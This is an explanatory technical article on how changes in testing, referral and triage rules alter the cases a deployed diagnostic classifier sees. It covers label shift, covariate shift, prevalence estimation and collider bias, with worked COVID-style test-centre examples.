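# How changes in testing, referral and triage policy alter the cases a deployed classifier receives

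## What a deployed classifier assumes about the cases it receives

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that takes measurements from a person, such as a chest X-ray, blood values or a recording of a cough, and scores how likely that person is to have a given condition. Hospitals and health services use classifiers to support diagnosis and sometimes to estimate how common a disease is. Before a classifier is deployed, its developers measure its error rates on people whose diagnoses they know. Those people came to be included for some reason, such as a symptom, a screening invitation or a doctor's referral. When those reasons change, the sick and the healthy people who reach the classifier can each differ from those the developers tested it on, and the measured error rates may no longer hold.

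Suppose developers build a classifier that detects a respiratory infection from voice recordings, at a time when test centres accept only people with a cough. Everyone in their data coughs, infected or not, so the classifier has to distinguish a cough caused by the infection from the cough of a smoker or an asthmatic. It does this fairly well and goes into service. Some months later, the health service opens testing to everyone. The program and the virus haven't changed, but many of the recordings now come from people who don't cough. This example is invented but close to a real case. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) describe a British testing programme in which the vast majority of people took a laboratory test because they had reported symptoms.

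A person starts in the population, meaning everyone who might have the infection, and she either has it or doesn't. The *selection rule* determines which members of the population reach the classifier. It may be a written criterion, a habit of referral or another model's threshold. Under the cough rule, if she has only a sore throat, she is never recorded. If she has a cough, the classifier receives her recording and either flags her or doesn't. A confirmed diagnosis may follow in a few days, in months, or never. For skin cancer, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that doctors refer patients for biopsy only when a skin examination raises suspicion, so a lesion that raises none never gets a laboratory diagnosis.

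### The vocabulary

The *class*, or label, of a case is the true condition that the classifier should predict, which in the cough example is infected or not infected. *Prevalence* is the share of positives among the cases under consideration, so a prevalence figure means little unless the group is specified. An infection may have a prevalence of 2% in a town and 20% among the people at the town's test centre. The *class-conditional distribution*, written $p(x|y)$, describes how the classifier's inputs $x$ vary among cases of one class $y$. For people with flu, it would include how many have a high fever and how many have none. Each class has its own distribution, and the one for healthy people matters as much as the one for sick people.

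*Sensitivity* is the share of positives that the classifier flags, and *specificity* is the share of negatives that it does not. A mammography program that flags 90 of 100 cancers has a sensitivity of 90%. If it leaves 950 of 1,000 healthy women unflagged, its specificity is 95% and its false-positive rate, which is one minus specificity, is 5%. Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the score at which the program starts to flag. The *AUC*, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A pneumonia model with an AUC of 0.8 ranks a random pneumonia X-ray above a random clear one 80% of the time. Sensitivity is calculated only from positives and specificity only from negatives, so if only the ratio of sick to healthy people changes, sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same,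 as van Amsterdam (2024) notes in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*.

In a *label shift*, prevalence changes while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2021) gives the example of a dengue outbreak, in which the proportion of patients with dengue rises but dengue patients have the same temperatures and white blood cell counts as before. In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs changes while $p(y|x)$, the probability of the class given the inputs, stays the same. For example, a hospital's patients may get older on average while the risk of stroke for a 75-year-old with a given blood pressure stays the same.

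The two assumptions nearly always exclude each other. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{p(x)},$$

so if prevalence $p(y)$ rises and $p(x|y)$ stays put, the probability of disease for a patient with given symptoms has to rise too. A cough in the middle of an epidemic is worse news than the same cough in a quiet summer. (The exception is an input that settles the class outright, in which case prevalence has nothing left to add.)

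### Estimating prevalence without diagnoses

A deployer who had a prompt, confirmed diagnosis for every case could count the errors and would need neither assumption, but few deployers have this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes labels after deployment as often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable. It also cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Most deployers instead have a set of old error rates and a stream of new flags.

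Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a hospital that trains a pneumonia classifier on X-rays from a year in which 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. For several months the classifier flags about 0.1% of patients, then in January it flags 5%. Without an assumption about what has changed, the hospital can't tell whether the classifier is still accurate or how many patients have pneumonia, because many combinations of prevalence and error rates would produce the same flags. Label shift assumes that each class still looks as it did in training. In a two-class problem, this leaves only the new prevalence unknown, and the deployer can work it out from the flags alone. The deployer can then use it to adjust the classifier. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) sets out a workflow that does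 this with an estimated prevalence and no newly annotated images.

The calculation is short. Write $\pi$ for the current prevalence among those who reach the classifier, $s$ for sensitivity, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $r$ for the flag rate, the share of all current cases that the classifier flags. Flags come either from positives, at rate $s$, or from negatives, at rate $f$:

$$r = s\pi + f(1-\pi).$$

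Collecting the terms in $\pi$ gives $r - f = (s - f)\pi$, and therefore

$$\pi = \frac{r-f}{s-f} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}.$$

This is the *confusion-matrix estimate*, named after the table of flags against true classes (the confusion matrix) from which the developers read $s$ and $f$. The first equation is true of any classifier on any day if $s$ and $f$ are the *current* rates, but the deployer has only the old ones. Lipton and colleagues prove that the old rates still apply under label shift. A fixed classifier's output depends on the class only through the input, so if the inputs within each class have the same distribution as before, the classifier flags the same share of each class as before.

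To see it work, keep the cough rule in force and let the infection spread. The developers measured a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. In October 1,000 coughing people come in, of whom 50 have the infection, and the classifier flags 40 of those and 95 of the 950 others, 135 in all. In December another 1,000 coughing people come in and 200 have the infection. Infected coughs sound as they did in October, and so do the rest. The classifier flags 160 of the infected and 80 of the uninfected, which makes 240. The deployer, who knows only the total, computes

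$$\frac{0.24 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.20,$$

and 20% is correct. The raw flag rate would have been a poor guide, at 24% in December and, worse, 13.5% in October, when the true figure was 5%. Notice also that the meaning of a flag has changed even though neither error rate has. In October 30% of flagged people had the infection, and in December 67% did.

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the specificity estimate came from only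 32 people without HIV. The corrected prevalence can therefore be very imprecise even where the assumption holds.

The formula cannot be used when $s = f$, because a classifier that flags the sick and the healthy equally often gives no information about how many of each there are. It can also return a prevalence below 0 or above 1 when the flag rate falls outside the range between $f$ and $s$. Edwards and colleagues note that one possible reason is that the validation data do not apply to the new sample. An impossible estimate is at least a warning, but error rates that have drifted will more often produce a wrong estimate that looks plausible.

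Likelihood-based estimates, which analysts often compute with an iterative procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM), use each case's full score instead of a yes-or-no flag and tend to be more precise. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that these estimates rest on the same label-shift assumption, and that the guarantee that they converge on the right answer also requires calibrated scores, meaning, for example, that about 30% of cases scored at 30% are positive.

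### Diseases cause symptoms

The usual argument for expecting $p(x|y)$ to stay the same is causal. It goes back to *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), which distinguished between predicting effects from their causes and predicting causes from their effects. Diagnosis is "anticausal" because it predicts a cause, such as an infection, from effects such as a fever and a shadow on the X-ray. If the virus acts on the body this winter as it did last winter, infected people should show the same range of symptoms even if an outbreak makes the disease more common. Lipton and colleagues call the assumption "strong but reasonable" for medical diagnosis. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, also accepts it because diseases cause symptoms, but calls it the strongest of the conditions behind the confusion-matrix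 estimate.

Van Amsterdam generalises the argument, predicting that when a diagnostic model moves between settings, its sensitivity, specificity and AUC should stay the same while its calibration gets worse. A simulation illustrates this with a screening programme (20% prevalence), a general practice (33%) and a hospital (50%). The marker follows one bell curve among the sick and another among the healthy, and neither curve changes between settings, so the simulation assumes a stable AUC. There is little real data yet to test the prediction. The paper's comparison of published heart-disease models covers 1,170 validation studies, of which only 16 concern diagnostic models.

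The argument has weaknesses even before selection is considered. Uninfected patients share no single disease mechanism, so their symptoms depend on what other illnesses are circulating. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off a sepsis alarm in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, after pandemic-related changes in its patients had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Plausibly, many patients *without* sepsis now had a fever from COVID-19, which could have altered that relationship without any change in sepsis itself.

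The positive cases can vary too. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, consider a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. People without the variant can still develop the disease through other causes, so the variant's sensitivity as a marker depends on how common those causes are. In their numerical example, sensitivity falls from 0.690 to 0.682 and specificity from 0.804 to 0.782 in a population where every cause is more common. The changes are small, and the example concerns prognosis, where the marker comes before the disease, but they weaken the idea that either figure is a fixed property of a test.

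The larger omission is selection. "Diseases cause symptoms" is a claim about the population, but the classifier receives only the part of the population that the selection rule lets through. Castro and colleagues rightly separate the process that generates the data from the process that gathers them. A constant disease mechanism does not guarantee that the gathering stays constant. If selection depended only on the class, each class would look the same after selection as before it, and label shift would still hold. But nobody can select on the class alone, because the class is not yet known. Test centres and doctors select on symptoms, and symptoms (or things closely tied to them) are the classifier's inputs. General practitioners do not send random samples of the sick and the healthy to hospital, although the simulated move from practice to hospital implies that they do. Patients also select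 themselves. Finlayson and colleagues mention that after a celebrity's diagnosis, people may come for evaluation with fewer symptoms or none.

Dive into Deep Learning gives a first-hand account of an extreme case, a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used students on a university campus as healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and other differences unrelated to the disease. The book classes this as covariate shift, which seems wrong by the chapter's own definition, because $p(y|x)$ differs between the company's data and a clinic. Blood typical of a healthy older man would count as a sign of disease in the data but not in the clinic. The biology of the disease was the same throughout, but healthy people entered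 the data by a different route from the one they would take in practice.

A milder version of this happens to the cough classifier when testing opens to everyone. The disease affects the body as it did before, but the infected people at the test centre now include some who do not cough, and the uninfected include many who feel fine. Both class-conditional distributions among the people who reach the classifier have therefore changed. The 80% and 10% figures described people with a cough. If the deployer still puts them into the formula, the resulting prevalence may well look believable even though the figures no longer apply.

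## How a new selection rule changes the appearance of each class

When the test centre stops asking for a cough, its infected visitors change and so do its uninfected ones. How far each group changes depends on the *selection probability*, the chance that a person with inputs $x$ and class $y$ reaches the classifier under a given selection rule. Write it $s(x,y)$. (A bare $s$ stood for sensitivity in the prevalence formula. An $s$ with brackets after it always means selection.)

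### The selection formula

Start with the infected people in a town. A share $p(x|y)$ of them has inputs $x$, and a fraction $s(x,y)$ of those reaches the classifier, so $p(x|y)\,s(x,y)$ is the share of all infected people who have inputs $x$ *and* turn up. Summing this over every value of $x$ gives the share who turn up at all, which is the average selection probability of the class:

$$s(y) = \sum_x p(x|y)\,s(x,y).$$

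Dividing the one by the other gives the distribution of inputs among the infected people whom the classifier actually receives:

$$p(x|y,\text{selected}) = p(x|y)\,\frac{s(x,y)}{s(y)}.$$

Within each class, a type of patient becomes more common if its chance of selection is above the class average, and rarer if it is below. Suppose half of all infected people cough, and 90% of the coughers but only 10% of the others come for a test. The average chance of selection among the infected is 50%, so the share of coughers among infected people who come for a test is $0.5 \times 0.9/0.5$, or 90%. The same formula applies to the uninfected, using their own average. Tasche (2022) derives it for any number of classes in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*.

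The appearance of each class depends only on the relative selection probabilities of its members. If the centre loses half its staff and turns away half of the people who come, chosen at random, all the selection probabilities halve and each class looks the same as before. Prevalence among the visitors depends on the average selection probability in each class, $s(1)$ for infected people and $s(0)$ for uninfected people. The odds of infection at the centre are the odds in the population times $s(1)/s(0)$.

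### Comparing the new rule with the old one

Tasche compares a population with a sample from it. A deployer usually needs a different comparison, because the earlier data also came through a selection rule. If the population itself has stayed the same, the deployer can write the formula once for each rule and divide, and the population distribution cancels:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x|y)}{p_{\text{old}}(x|y)} = \frac{s_{\text{new}}(x,y)}{s_{\text{old}}(x,y)} \times \frac{s_{\text{old}}(y)}{s_{\text{new}}(y)}.$$

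The second factor is a single number for each class, so any change in a class's appearance comes from $\rho(x,y)$, the ratio of new to old selection probabilities. Label shift holds exactly when $\rho$ does not vary with $x$ within a class. If $\rho$ equals some constant $c$ for every infected person, the class's average selection probability changes by the same factor, the two factors cancel, and infected visitors look as they did before. Conversely, if a class looks the same under both rules, the left-hand side is 1 everywhere, so $\rho$ must equal $s_{\text{new}}(y)/s_{\text{old}}(y)$, which does not depend on $x$.

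Heavily selected data need not be a problem if the same selection applies where the classifier is used. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, point out that a model developed on people tested in London should do well in the North East of England if the same factors lead people to get tested in both places. They expect it to do worse at predicting infection in general, rather than among the tested. Conversely, error rates measured on a perfect random sample of the population may not hold when a classifier receives only people who meet a symptom criterion.

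A change of rule produces covariate shift if, at every $x$, the ratio $\rho$ is the same for the infected and the uninfected. By Bayes' rule, the odds of infection for a visitor with inputs $x$ are the population odds for that $x$ times $s(x,1)/s(x,0)$, and such a change leaves these odds the same. Tasche proves a version of this for a population and a sample, which differ by covariate shift if and only if selection is independent of the class given the features.

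We can picture $\rho$ as a table with a row for each kind of input and a column for each class. The values are constant within each column under label shift and within each row under covariate shift, but most real rule changes will produce neither pattern.

### Selection on the class alone, or on the inputs alone

Researchers can select on the class alone if they already know it. In a case-control study, they might take every confirmed case of a rare disease and a random sample of people without it. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) gives such studies as a common source of label shift. Sick people are far more common in the study than in the population, but their features have the same distribution as those of sick people in general, because the fraction in the formula is 1 when $s(x,y) = s(y)$. The random sampling is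 important, since cases from a specialist clinic and controls from a blood drive would not be selected on class alone.

Selecting cases by their inputs alone causes covariate shift. Dockès and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which a model estimates tumour volume from a CT image, and the people assembling the data discard some images based on their appearance, for instance because they are noisy. Since selection depends only on the image, the relationship between image and tumour volume does not change.

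Sensitivity and specificity, by contrast, can change. Suppose a clinic uses a stroke model whose inputs are age and blood pressure, and decides to see only people over 60. Its healthy patients are now older too, so age separates them less well from the sick, and the model will flag a larger share of them. The confusion-matrix estimate of prevalence relies on the old error rates, so it is no longer suitable. Averaging the model's predicted probabilities would give the right prevalence, provided they were already accurate at each $x$. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, tested six prevalence estimators under several kinds of shift and found that none worked well under all of them. They also warn that predicted probabilities may be poor for kinds of inputs that were rare in training but have since become common.

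A selection rule produces covariate shift only if it uses no information related to the disease beyond the classifier's own inputs. Another model's score can meet this condition if it depends only on those inputs. A doctor who selects patients after looking at their faces and asking how they slept is using additional information, so the condition fails.

### Selection on symptoms the classifier does not receive

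Test centres and doctors mostly select on something else, such as a symptom $h$ that is related to both the disease and the inputs but is not itself an input. The cough classifier receives a recording, and nobody tells it whether the person has a fever. If the centre admits people according to fever, the selection probability in terms of $x$ and $y$ is an average over the people with and without one:

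$$s(x,y) = \sum_h s(h)\,p(h|x,y).$$

The written rule includes neither the recording nor infection status, but the right-hand side generally depends on both. Infected people are more likely to have a fever, and among them, those with a fever may sound worse. Changing the rule therefore usually changes both how each class sounds, $p(x|y)$, and the probability of infection for a given recording, $p(y|x)$. The first stays the same if fever is unrelated to the sound of the cough within each class, and the second stays the same if fever adds no information about infection once the recording is known. Neither condition is likely to hold for a symptom that a health service chose as a criterion.

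The hidden variable can be unrelated to the disease. In another version of their tumour simulation, Dockès and colleagues add a contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on a scan. The image value is the sum of tumour volume, dose and noise, and patients with a low dose are less likely to enter the data. Dose is unrelated to tumour volume, so selection leaves the distribution of tumour volume, the outcome, unchanged. But it changes both conditional distributions. Because the selected patients mostly had high doses, a tumour of a given size produces a higher image value than in the population, and a given image value corresponds to a smaller tumour.

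van Amsterdam reaches the same conclusion for a third variable that causes both the feature and the outcome. One of his examples predicts lung cancer from yellow fingers. Smoking is the obvious common cause, and if the share of smokers among the patients changes, neither $p(x|y)$ nor $p(y|x)$ carries over.

Each class can also be thought of as a mixture. Both the infected and the uninfected include people with and without fever, and a new selection rule changes the proportions within each class. Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem with search results in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*. They wanted to estimate the share of each demographic group among the items a search engine returns, such as the candidates a hiring platform shows a recruiter. Their training data consisted mostly of items irrelevant to any given search, while the search results were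 mostly relevant, so each group looked different in the two. They knew of no earlier prevalence estimator that was robust to this kind of selection. They attribute the problem to the data chosen for measuring the classifier's error rates rather than to the classifier itself, and the same reasoning applies to a test centre.

If the symptom is recorded, the deployer can use separate error rates for people with and without it, provided the old data contain both groups. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes a shift in which the distribution of inputs stays the same within each combination of class and some recorded feature $z$, while the probability of the class given $z$ may change. Selection on a recorded symptom fits this model well. Among infected people with a fever, for example, everyone has the same chance of admission, so the rule cannot change how that group sounds.

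The record of how patients were selected is often incomplete. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) give the example of a hospital whose patients differ from the wider population in income, education and disability, when only income and education are available for both groups. They calculate an upper limit on the model's average error in the population rather than trying to recover its exact performance there, which is probably more honest when part of the selection rule is unknown.

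### Selection on class and features together

In the remaining case, selection depends directly on both the class and a feature. Looking only at the selected people can then create an association between the class and the feature where none existed, or strengthen, weaken or reverse an existing one. Epidemiologists call this *collider bias* because two causes "collide" in a common effect, here selection.

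Griffith and colleagues illustrate selection bias with a school that admits pupils for academic or sporting ability. The two abilities are nearly unrelated among children in general but strongly related among the school's pupils, because a pupil who is bad at sport was probably admitted for academic ability. Their medical example is a simplified picture of British testing up to late April 2020, when the people tested were either frontline health workers or members of the public ill enough to need hospital care. Health workers entered the data however mild their illness, while everyone else entered only with severe symptoms, so being a health worker would appear to be associated with mild disease.

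The selection formula shows when this happens and in which direction. Let $x$ be 1 for health workers and 0 for others, and let $y$ be 1 for severe illness and 0 otherwise. The odds ratio, a standard measure of association that equals 1 when there is none, becomes

$$\text{OR}_{\text{selected}} = \text{OR}_{\text{population}} \times \frac{s(1,1)\,s(0,0)}{s(1,0)\,s(0,1)}.$$

Suppose 2% of people who are neither health workers nor severely ill get a test, along with 40% of those who are only one of these and 60% of those who are both. The multiplier is $(0.6 \times 0.02)/(0.4 \times 0.4)$, or 0.075, so two characteristics with no association in the population have a very strong negative association in the sample. For the multiplier to equal 1, people with both characteristics would need a selection probability of 800%. Two strong reasons for selection therefore tend to produce a negative association,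 because no probability can exceed 1. Griffith and colleagues state the general rule that the association is positive if the two causes combine more than multiplicatively, negative if they combine less than multiplicatively, and absent if they multiply exactly.

Exact multiplication means that $s(x,y)$ is a function of $x$ times a function of $y$, which statisticians call *factorizable joint shift*. Building on work by Dong and colleagues, Tasche (2026) proves in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that any such shift is a label shift followed by a covariate shift. The covariate shift changes what each class looks like, so the old sensitivity and specificity no longer hold. Without class labels from the new data, the deployer cannot estimate the two parts and undo them, because many different combinations fit equally well (Tasche, 2022). Knowing the prevalence from an outside source would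 help, but it would also reduce the need for the estimate.

Selection can depend on the class before anyone has diagnosed it, usually through a good proxy. For example, a person may come to the centre to confirm a positive home test, or a contact tracer may send someone whose whole household is ill. A symptom the centre doesn't record has the same effect, as the averaged formula for fever showed, and the two cases are hard to separate mathematically. The practical difference is that the centre could start recording fever immediately.

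### Is hospital admission selection on the class?

Castro and colleagues sort selection into four types by what it depends on. They write about medical imaging, where the input is an image, and they call whatever the model predicts the "target". They use "population shift" for covariate shift caused by a different mix of people, and "prevalence shift" for label shift.

| Selection depends on | Their examples | Resulting bias |
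|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random) | Uniform subsampling, randomised trial | None |
| The image | Choosing people by anatomical traits or lesions | Population shift |
| The image | Discarding noisy or low-contrast scans | Acquisition shift (a change in how images are taken) |
| The target | Hospital admission, filtering by disease, quality control of annotations, class balancing | Prevalence shift |
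| Both | Curated benchmark dataset | Spurious association |

The categories are useful, but hospital admission looks misplaced in the target row. It would belong there only if hospitals admitted random samples of people with the disease and of people without it. *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias* reports that only about 15% of COVID-19 cases, the most severe, need hospital care. These cases presumably also have the most striking X-rays. Suppose a program flags 95% of infected people who are ill enough for admission and 50% of other infected people. Its sensitivity is then 95% on the ward but 57% among all infected people. The uninfected patients on the ward are not a random sample either, because they were admitted for problems such as heart failure, another type of pneumonia or a broken hip.

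Label shift holds between two hospitals that admit patients at the same level of severity and differ only in how common the disease is around them, because the ratio of their selection probabilities is constant. It does not hold between either hospital and its town. It also holds between October and December at a single hospital, provided the admission threshold stays the same. But in a bad epidemic beds run short and the threshold tends to rise, just when the deployer most wants to track prevalence.

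Some of the other entries are safer. A developer who balances the classes by drawing at random within each one selects on the class alone. Quality control of annotations is more doubtful, because the cases annotators disagree on are likely to be borderline. Castro and colleagues' skin-cancer example, in which a suspicious appearance leads to a biopsy, seems to belong in the image row, at least if the dermatologist relies only on what the image shows.

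### A worked example

An infection causes symptoms in 65% of infected people, and 20% of uninfected people have similar symptoms for other reasons. A classifier that does not receive the symptoms flags people at these rates:

| | Infected | Uninfected |
|---|---|---|
| With symptoms | 90% | 40% |
| Without symptoms | 30% | 5% |

The developers measured its error rates while the test centre accepted only people with symptoms. They therefore recorded a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.40. If the centre now tests everyone, the rates become weighted averages over people with and without symptoms:

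$$\text{sensitivity} = 0.65 \times 0.90 + 0.35 \times 0.30 = 0.69,$$

$$\text{false-positive rate} = 0.20 \times 0.40 + 0.80 \times 0.05 = 0.12.$$

Although neither the infection nor the program has changed, the classifier now misses 31% of infected people, up from 10%. It also raises far fewer false alarms, because most uninfected people feel well and are easy to clear.

Now take a town of 10,000 people in which 20% have the infection. Of the 2,000 infected people, 1,300 have symptoms and 700 do not. Of the 8,000 uninfected, 1,600 have symptoms and 6,400 do not. Under the old rule the centre tests 2,900 people, of whom 1,300 (45%) have the infection. The classifier flags 1,170 infected people and 640 uninfected ones, a flag rate of 62.4%, and the confusion-matrix estimate is

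$$\frac{0.624 - 0.40}{0.90 - 0.40} = 0.45,$$

which is correct.

Next the centre admits everyone with symptoms and one in ten of the people without them, which adds 70 infected people and 640 uninfected ones. By the selection formula, infected people have an average selection probability of $0.65 + 0.35 \times 0.1 = 0.685$, so people with symptoms make up $0.65/0.685$, or 95%, of the infected people tested. Among uninfected people the average is $0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.1 = 0.28$, so people with symptoms make up only 71% of those tested. The new rule changes the appearance of the infected group only slightly, and that of the uninfected group much more. Sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.87, and the false-positive rate falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

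The centre now tests 3,610 people, of whom 1,370 have the infection, so the true prevalence among the tested is 38%. The classifier flags 1,863 of them, or 51.6%. The deployer, who still has the old error rates, calculates

$$\frac{0.516 - 0.40}{0.90 - 0.40} = 0.23.$$

Prevalence among the tested did fall, but only from 45% to 38%. The deployer sees a drop from 45% to 23% and might well conclude that the epidemic is receding, although it has not changed in the town.

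| People without symptoms admitted | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flag rate | True prevalence among the tested | Estimate from old rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.40 | 62% | 45% | 45% |
| One in ten | 0.87 | 0.30 | 52% | 38% | 23% |
| One in four | 0.83 | 0.23 | 42% | 32% | 3% |
| All | 0.69 | 0.12 | 23% | 20% | −33% |

A little algebra shows where the error comes from. Substituting the true current rates into the estimate gives

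$$\text{estimate} - \pi = \frac{\pi\,\Delta_{\text{sens}} + (1-\pi)\,\Delta_{\text{fpr}}}{\text{old sensitivity} - \text{old false-positive rate}},$$

where $\pi$ is the true prevalence among the tested and each $\Delta$ is the new rate minus the old one. With one in ten admitted, the fall in sensitivity accounts for about 2 percentage points of the error and the fall in the false-positive rate for about 12. Discussions of a changed rule naturally dwell on the sick people it newly lets in, but in this example most of the damage comes from the healthy ones. The denominator matters too. It is 0.5 here, so it doubles whatever error the numerator contains, and a weaker classifier would magnify it more.

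People without symptoms are less likely to be flagged whether or not they have the infection, so admitting them lowers both rates, and both changes make the estimate too low. Tightening the rule has the opposite effect. If the developers had measured rates of 0.69 and 0.12 under universal testing and the centre then tested only people with symptoms, the estimate would be 88% when the true figure was 45%.

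### Why one failure is silent and the other visible

The estimated prevalence falls between 0% and 100% whenever the flag rate lies between the old false-positive rate and the old sensitivity, here 40% and 90%. For example, a flag rate of 51.6% gives a plausible estimate of 23%. The flag rate is the deployer's only observation and prevalence is the only unknown, so the equation always has a solution, and the deployer has no other data to check it against.

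With universal testing, the flag rate is 23.4%, which is lower than any mixture of the old infected and old uninfected groups could produce. The formula therefore gives a prevalence of −33%. With 10,000 people, the sampling error in the flag rate would be under one percentage point, which is too small to explain this result, so the old error rates must be wrong.

With the same numbers, the prevalence estimate turns negative only when the flag rate falls below 40%, which happens only if the centre admits more than about 28% of people without symptoms. Up to that point, the estimate falls from 45% to zero while the true prevalence falls from 45% to 31%. Every estimate in that range is a possible value, so a deployer who waits for an impossible one would miss all of these changes. A better classifier would give even less warning, because with an old false-positive rate of 5%, the flag rate would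 have to drop below 5% before the estimate turned negative.

An impossible prevalence estimate can go unnoticed if it is adjusted before it is reported. Writing about antibody surveys in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) complain that the estimator often returns negative values. When prevalence is close to zero, a slightly negative estimate may be only noise, so analysts understandably correct it. The estimator in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, for example, replaces any negative value with zero. At the test centre, that would turn −33%, a clear warning, into a report that nobody has the infection. Edwards and colleagues suggest instead using impossible values to rule out the combinations of sensitivity and specificity that produce them. A flag rate of 23.4% rules out a sensitivity of 0.90 combined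 with a false-positive rate of 0.40, though a flag rate of 51.6% does not.

*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) claims that label shift cannot be distinguished from covariate shift without class labels. This seems slightly too strong as a general statement. Label shift requires the new inputs to be a mixture of the two old classes, and unlabelled data sometimes show that they are not. Unlabelled data can't refute covariate shift, which is compatible with any new mix of inputs that the old data covered. But when the new inputs do fit a mixture of the old classes, as at 51.6%, the deployer cannot tell from the flags alone which assumption is true, or whether either is.

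### What happens to calibration

Suppose the classifier reports a probability with each result, and the developers calibrated it on the earlier visitors. It then reports a 65% chance of infection for flagged visitors (1,170 of 1,810) and a 12% chance for unflagged visitors (130 of 1,090).

| | Infected among flagged | Infected among unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 65% | 12% |
| One in ten without symptoms | 64% | 10% |
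| Universal testing | 59% | 8% |

So calibration barely worsens, although sensitivity and the false-positive rate change a lot. This is the reverse of what van Amsterdam predicts for diagnostic models, because here the mix of people within each class changes as well as the prevalence. He acknowledges that reviews of diagnostic models find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence. Averaging the old probabilities over the people tested gives a prevalence of 39% when one in ten are admitted (the true value is 38%) and 24% under universal testing (the true value is 20%). These are much better than the earlier estimates of 23% and −33%.

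The old probabilities remain roughly accurate here because the flag already carries much of the information in the symptoms, so changing a symptom-based selection rule resembles covariate shift more than label shift. They would be much less accurate for a classifier whose inputs had little to do with the symptoms.

Good overall calibration also hides an error for people without symptoms. Under universal testing, the classifier flags 530 of them, and 210 have the infection. Their actual chance of infection is about 40%, but the classifier reports 65%. Overall calibration remains good because they make up less than a quarter of all the people flagged.

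A deployer who trusts the wrong prevalence estimate can make predictions less accurate. Under label shift, the standard correction is to adjust each predicted probability to the new prevalence by Bayes' rule. A deployer who estimated the prevalence at 23% would lower the probability for a flagged person from 65% to about 40%, and for an unflagged person from 12% to about 5%. With one in ten admitted, the true figures are 64% and 10%, close to the uncorrected predictions.

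### Groups that the old rule excluded

The deployer cannot use the old data to replace 0.90 and 0.40 with the rates for the new mix of people. Those rates depend on how the classifier behaves on people without symptoms, and the old data contain none. Their old selection probability was zero, so calculating $\rho$ would require dividing by zero. In statistical terms, these people lie outside the *support* of the old data, the range of cases that had some chance of appearing in it.

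Tasche's selection model assumes that everyone has a positive chance of selection. Liu and colleagues also need the selected data to cover every kind of case in the population. Strict criteria break this assumption because they deliberately exclude some kinds of case. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset. If it has too few women, giving each woman more weight can restore the balance, but if it has only men, reweighting can't correct the imbalance.

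Without data on people who have no symptoms, the deployer can only put bounds on the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate under universal testing. Even if she knows that 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms, the classifier might flag anywhere between none and all of the rest. Its sensitivity could then lie between 0.59 and 0.94, and its false-positive rate between 0.08 and 0.88. The range for the false-positive rate is so wide that it is nearly useless, because 80% of uninfected people have no symptoms.

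Widening a rule is therefore harder to handle than narrowing it. When a centre goes from testing everyone to testing only people with symptoms, the old data already include the people who will keep coming. If the centre recorded symptoms, the deployer can pick those people out and recalculate the error rates in an afternoon, which corrects the estimate from 88% to 45%. A centre that goes the other way needs new data, because its old data don't include people without symptoms.

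Even a small number of exceptions to the old rule would help, provided there were enough to estimate from. Tasche notes that events with very small probabilities can look impossible in practice even when they are mathematically possible. If the centre had tested one in a thousand of the town's people without symptoms, its records would contain about seven of them, and probably no more than one or two with the infection. That would satisfy the formal condition for support but would not give the deployer a usable estimate of sensitivity in that group.

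## COVID-19 testing: from symptomatic patients to open testing

Britain changed its rules for COVID-19 testing at least five times between 2020 and 2024, compared with once for the test centre in the worked example. Each change affected whether some people, both infected and uninfected, could get a test. During the pandemic, researchers in many countries built classifiers using data from people who qualified for a test. Some measured accuracy on more than one group, which makes it possible to see how much of a good result came from the selection rule.

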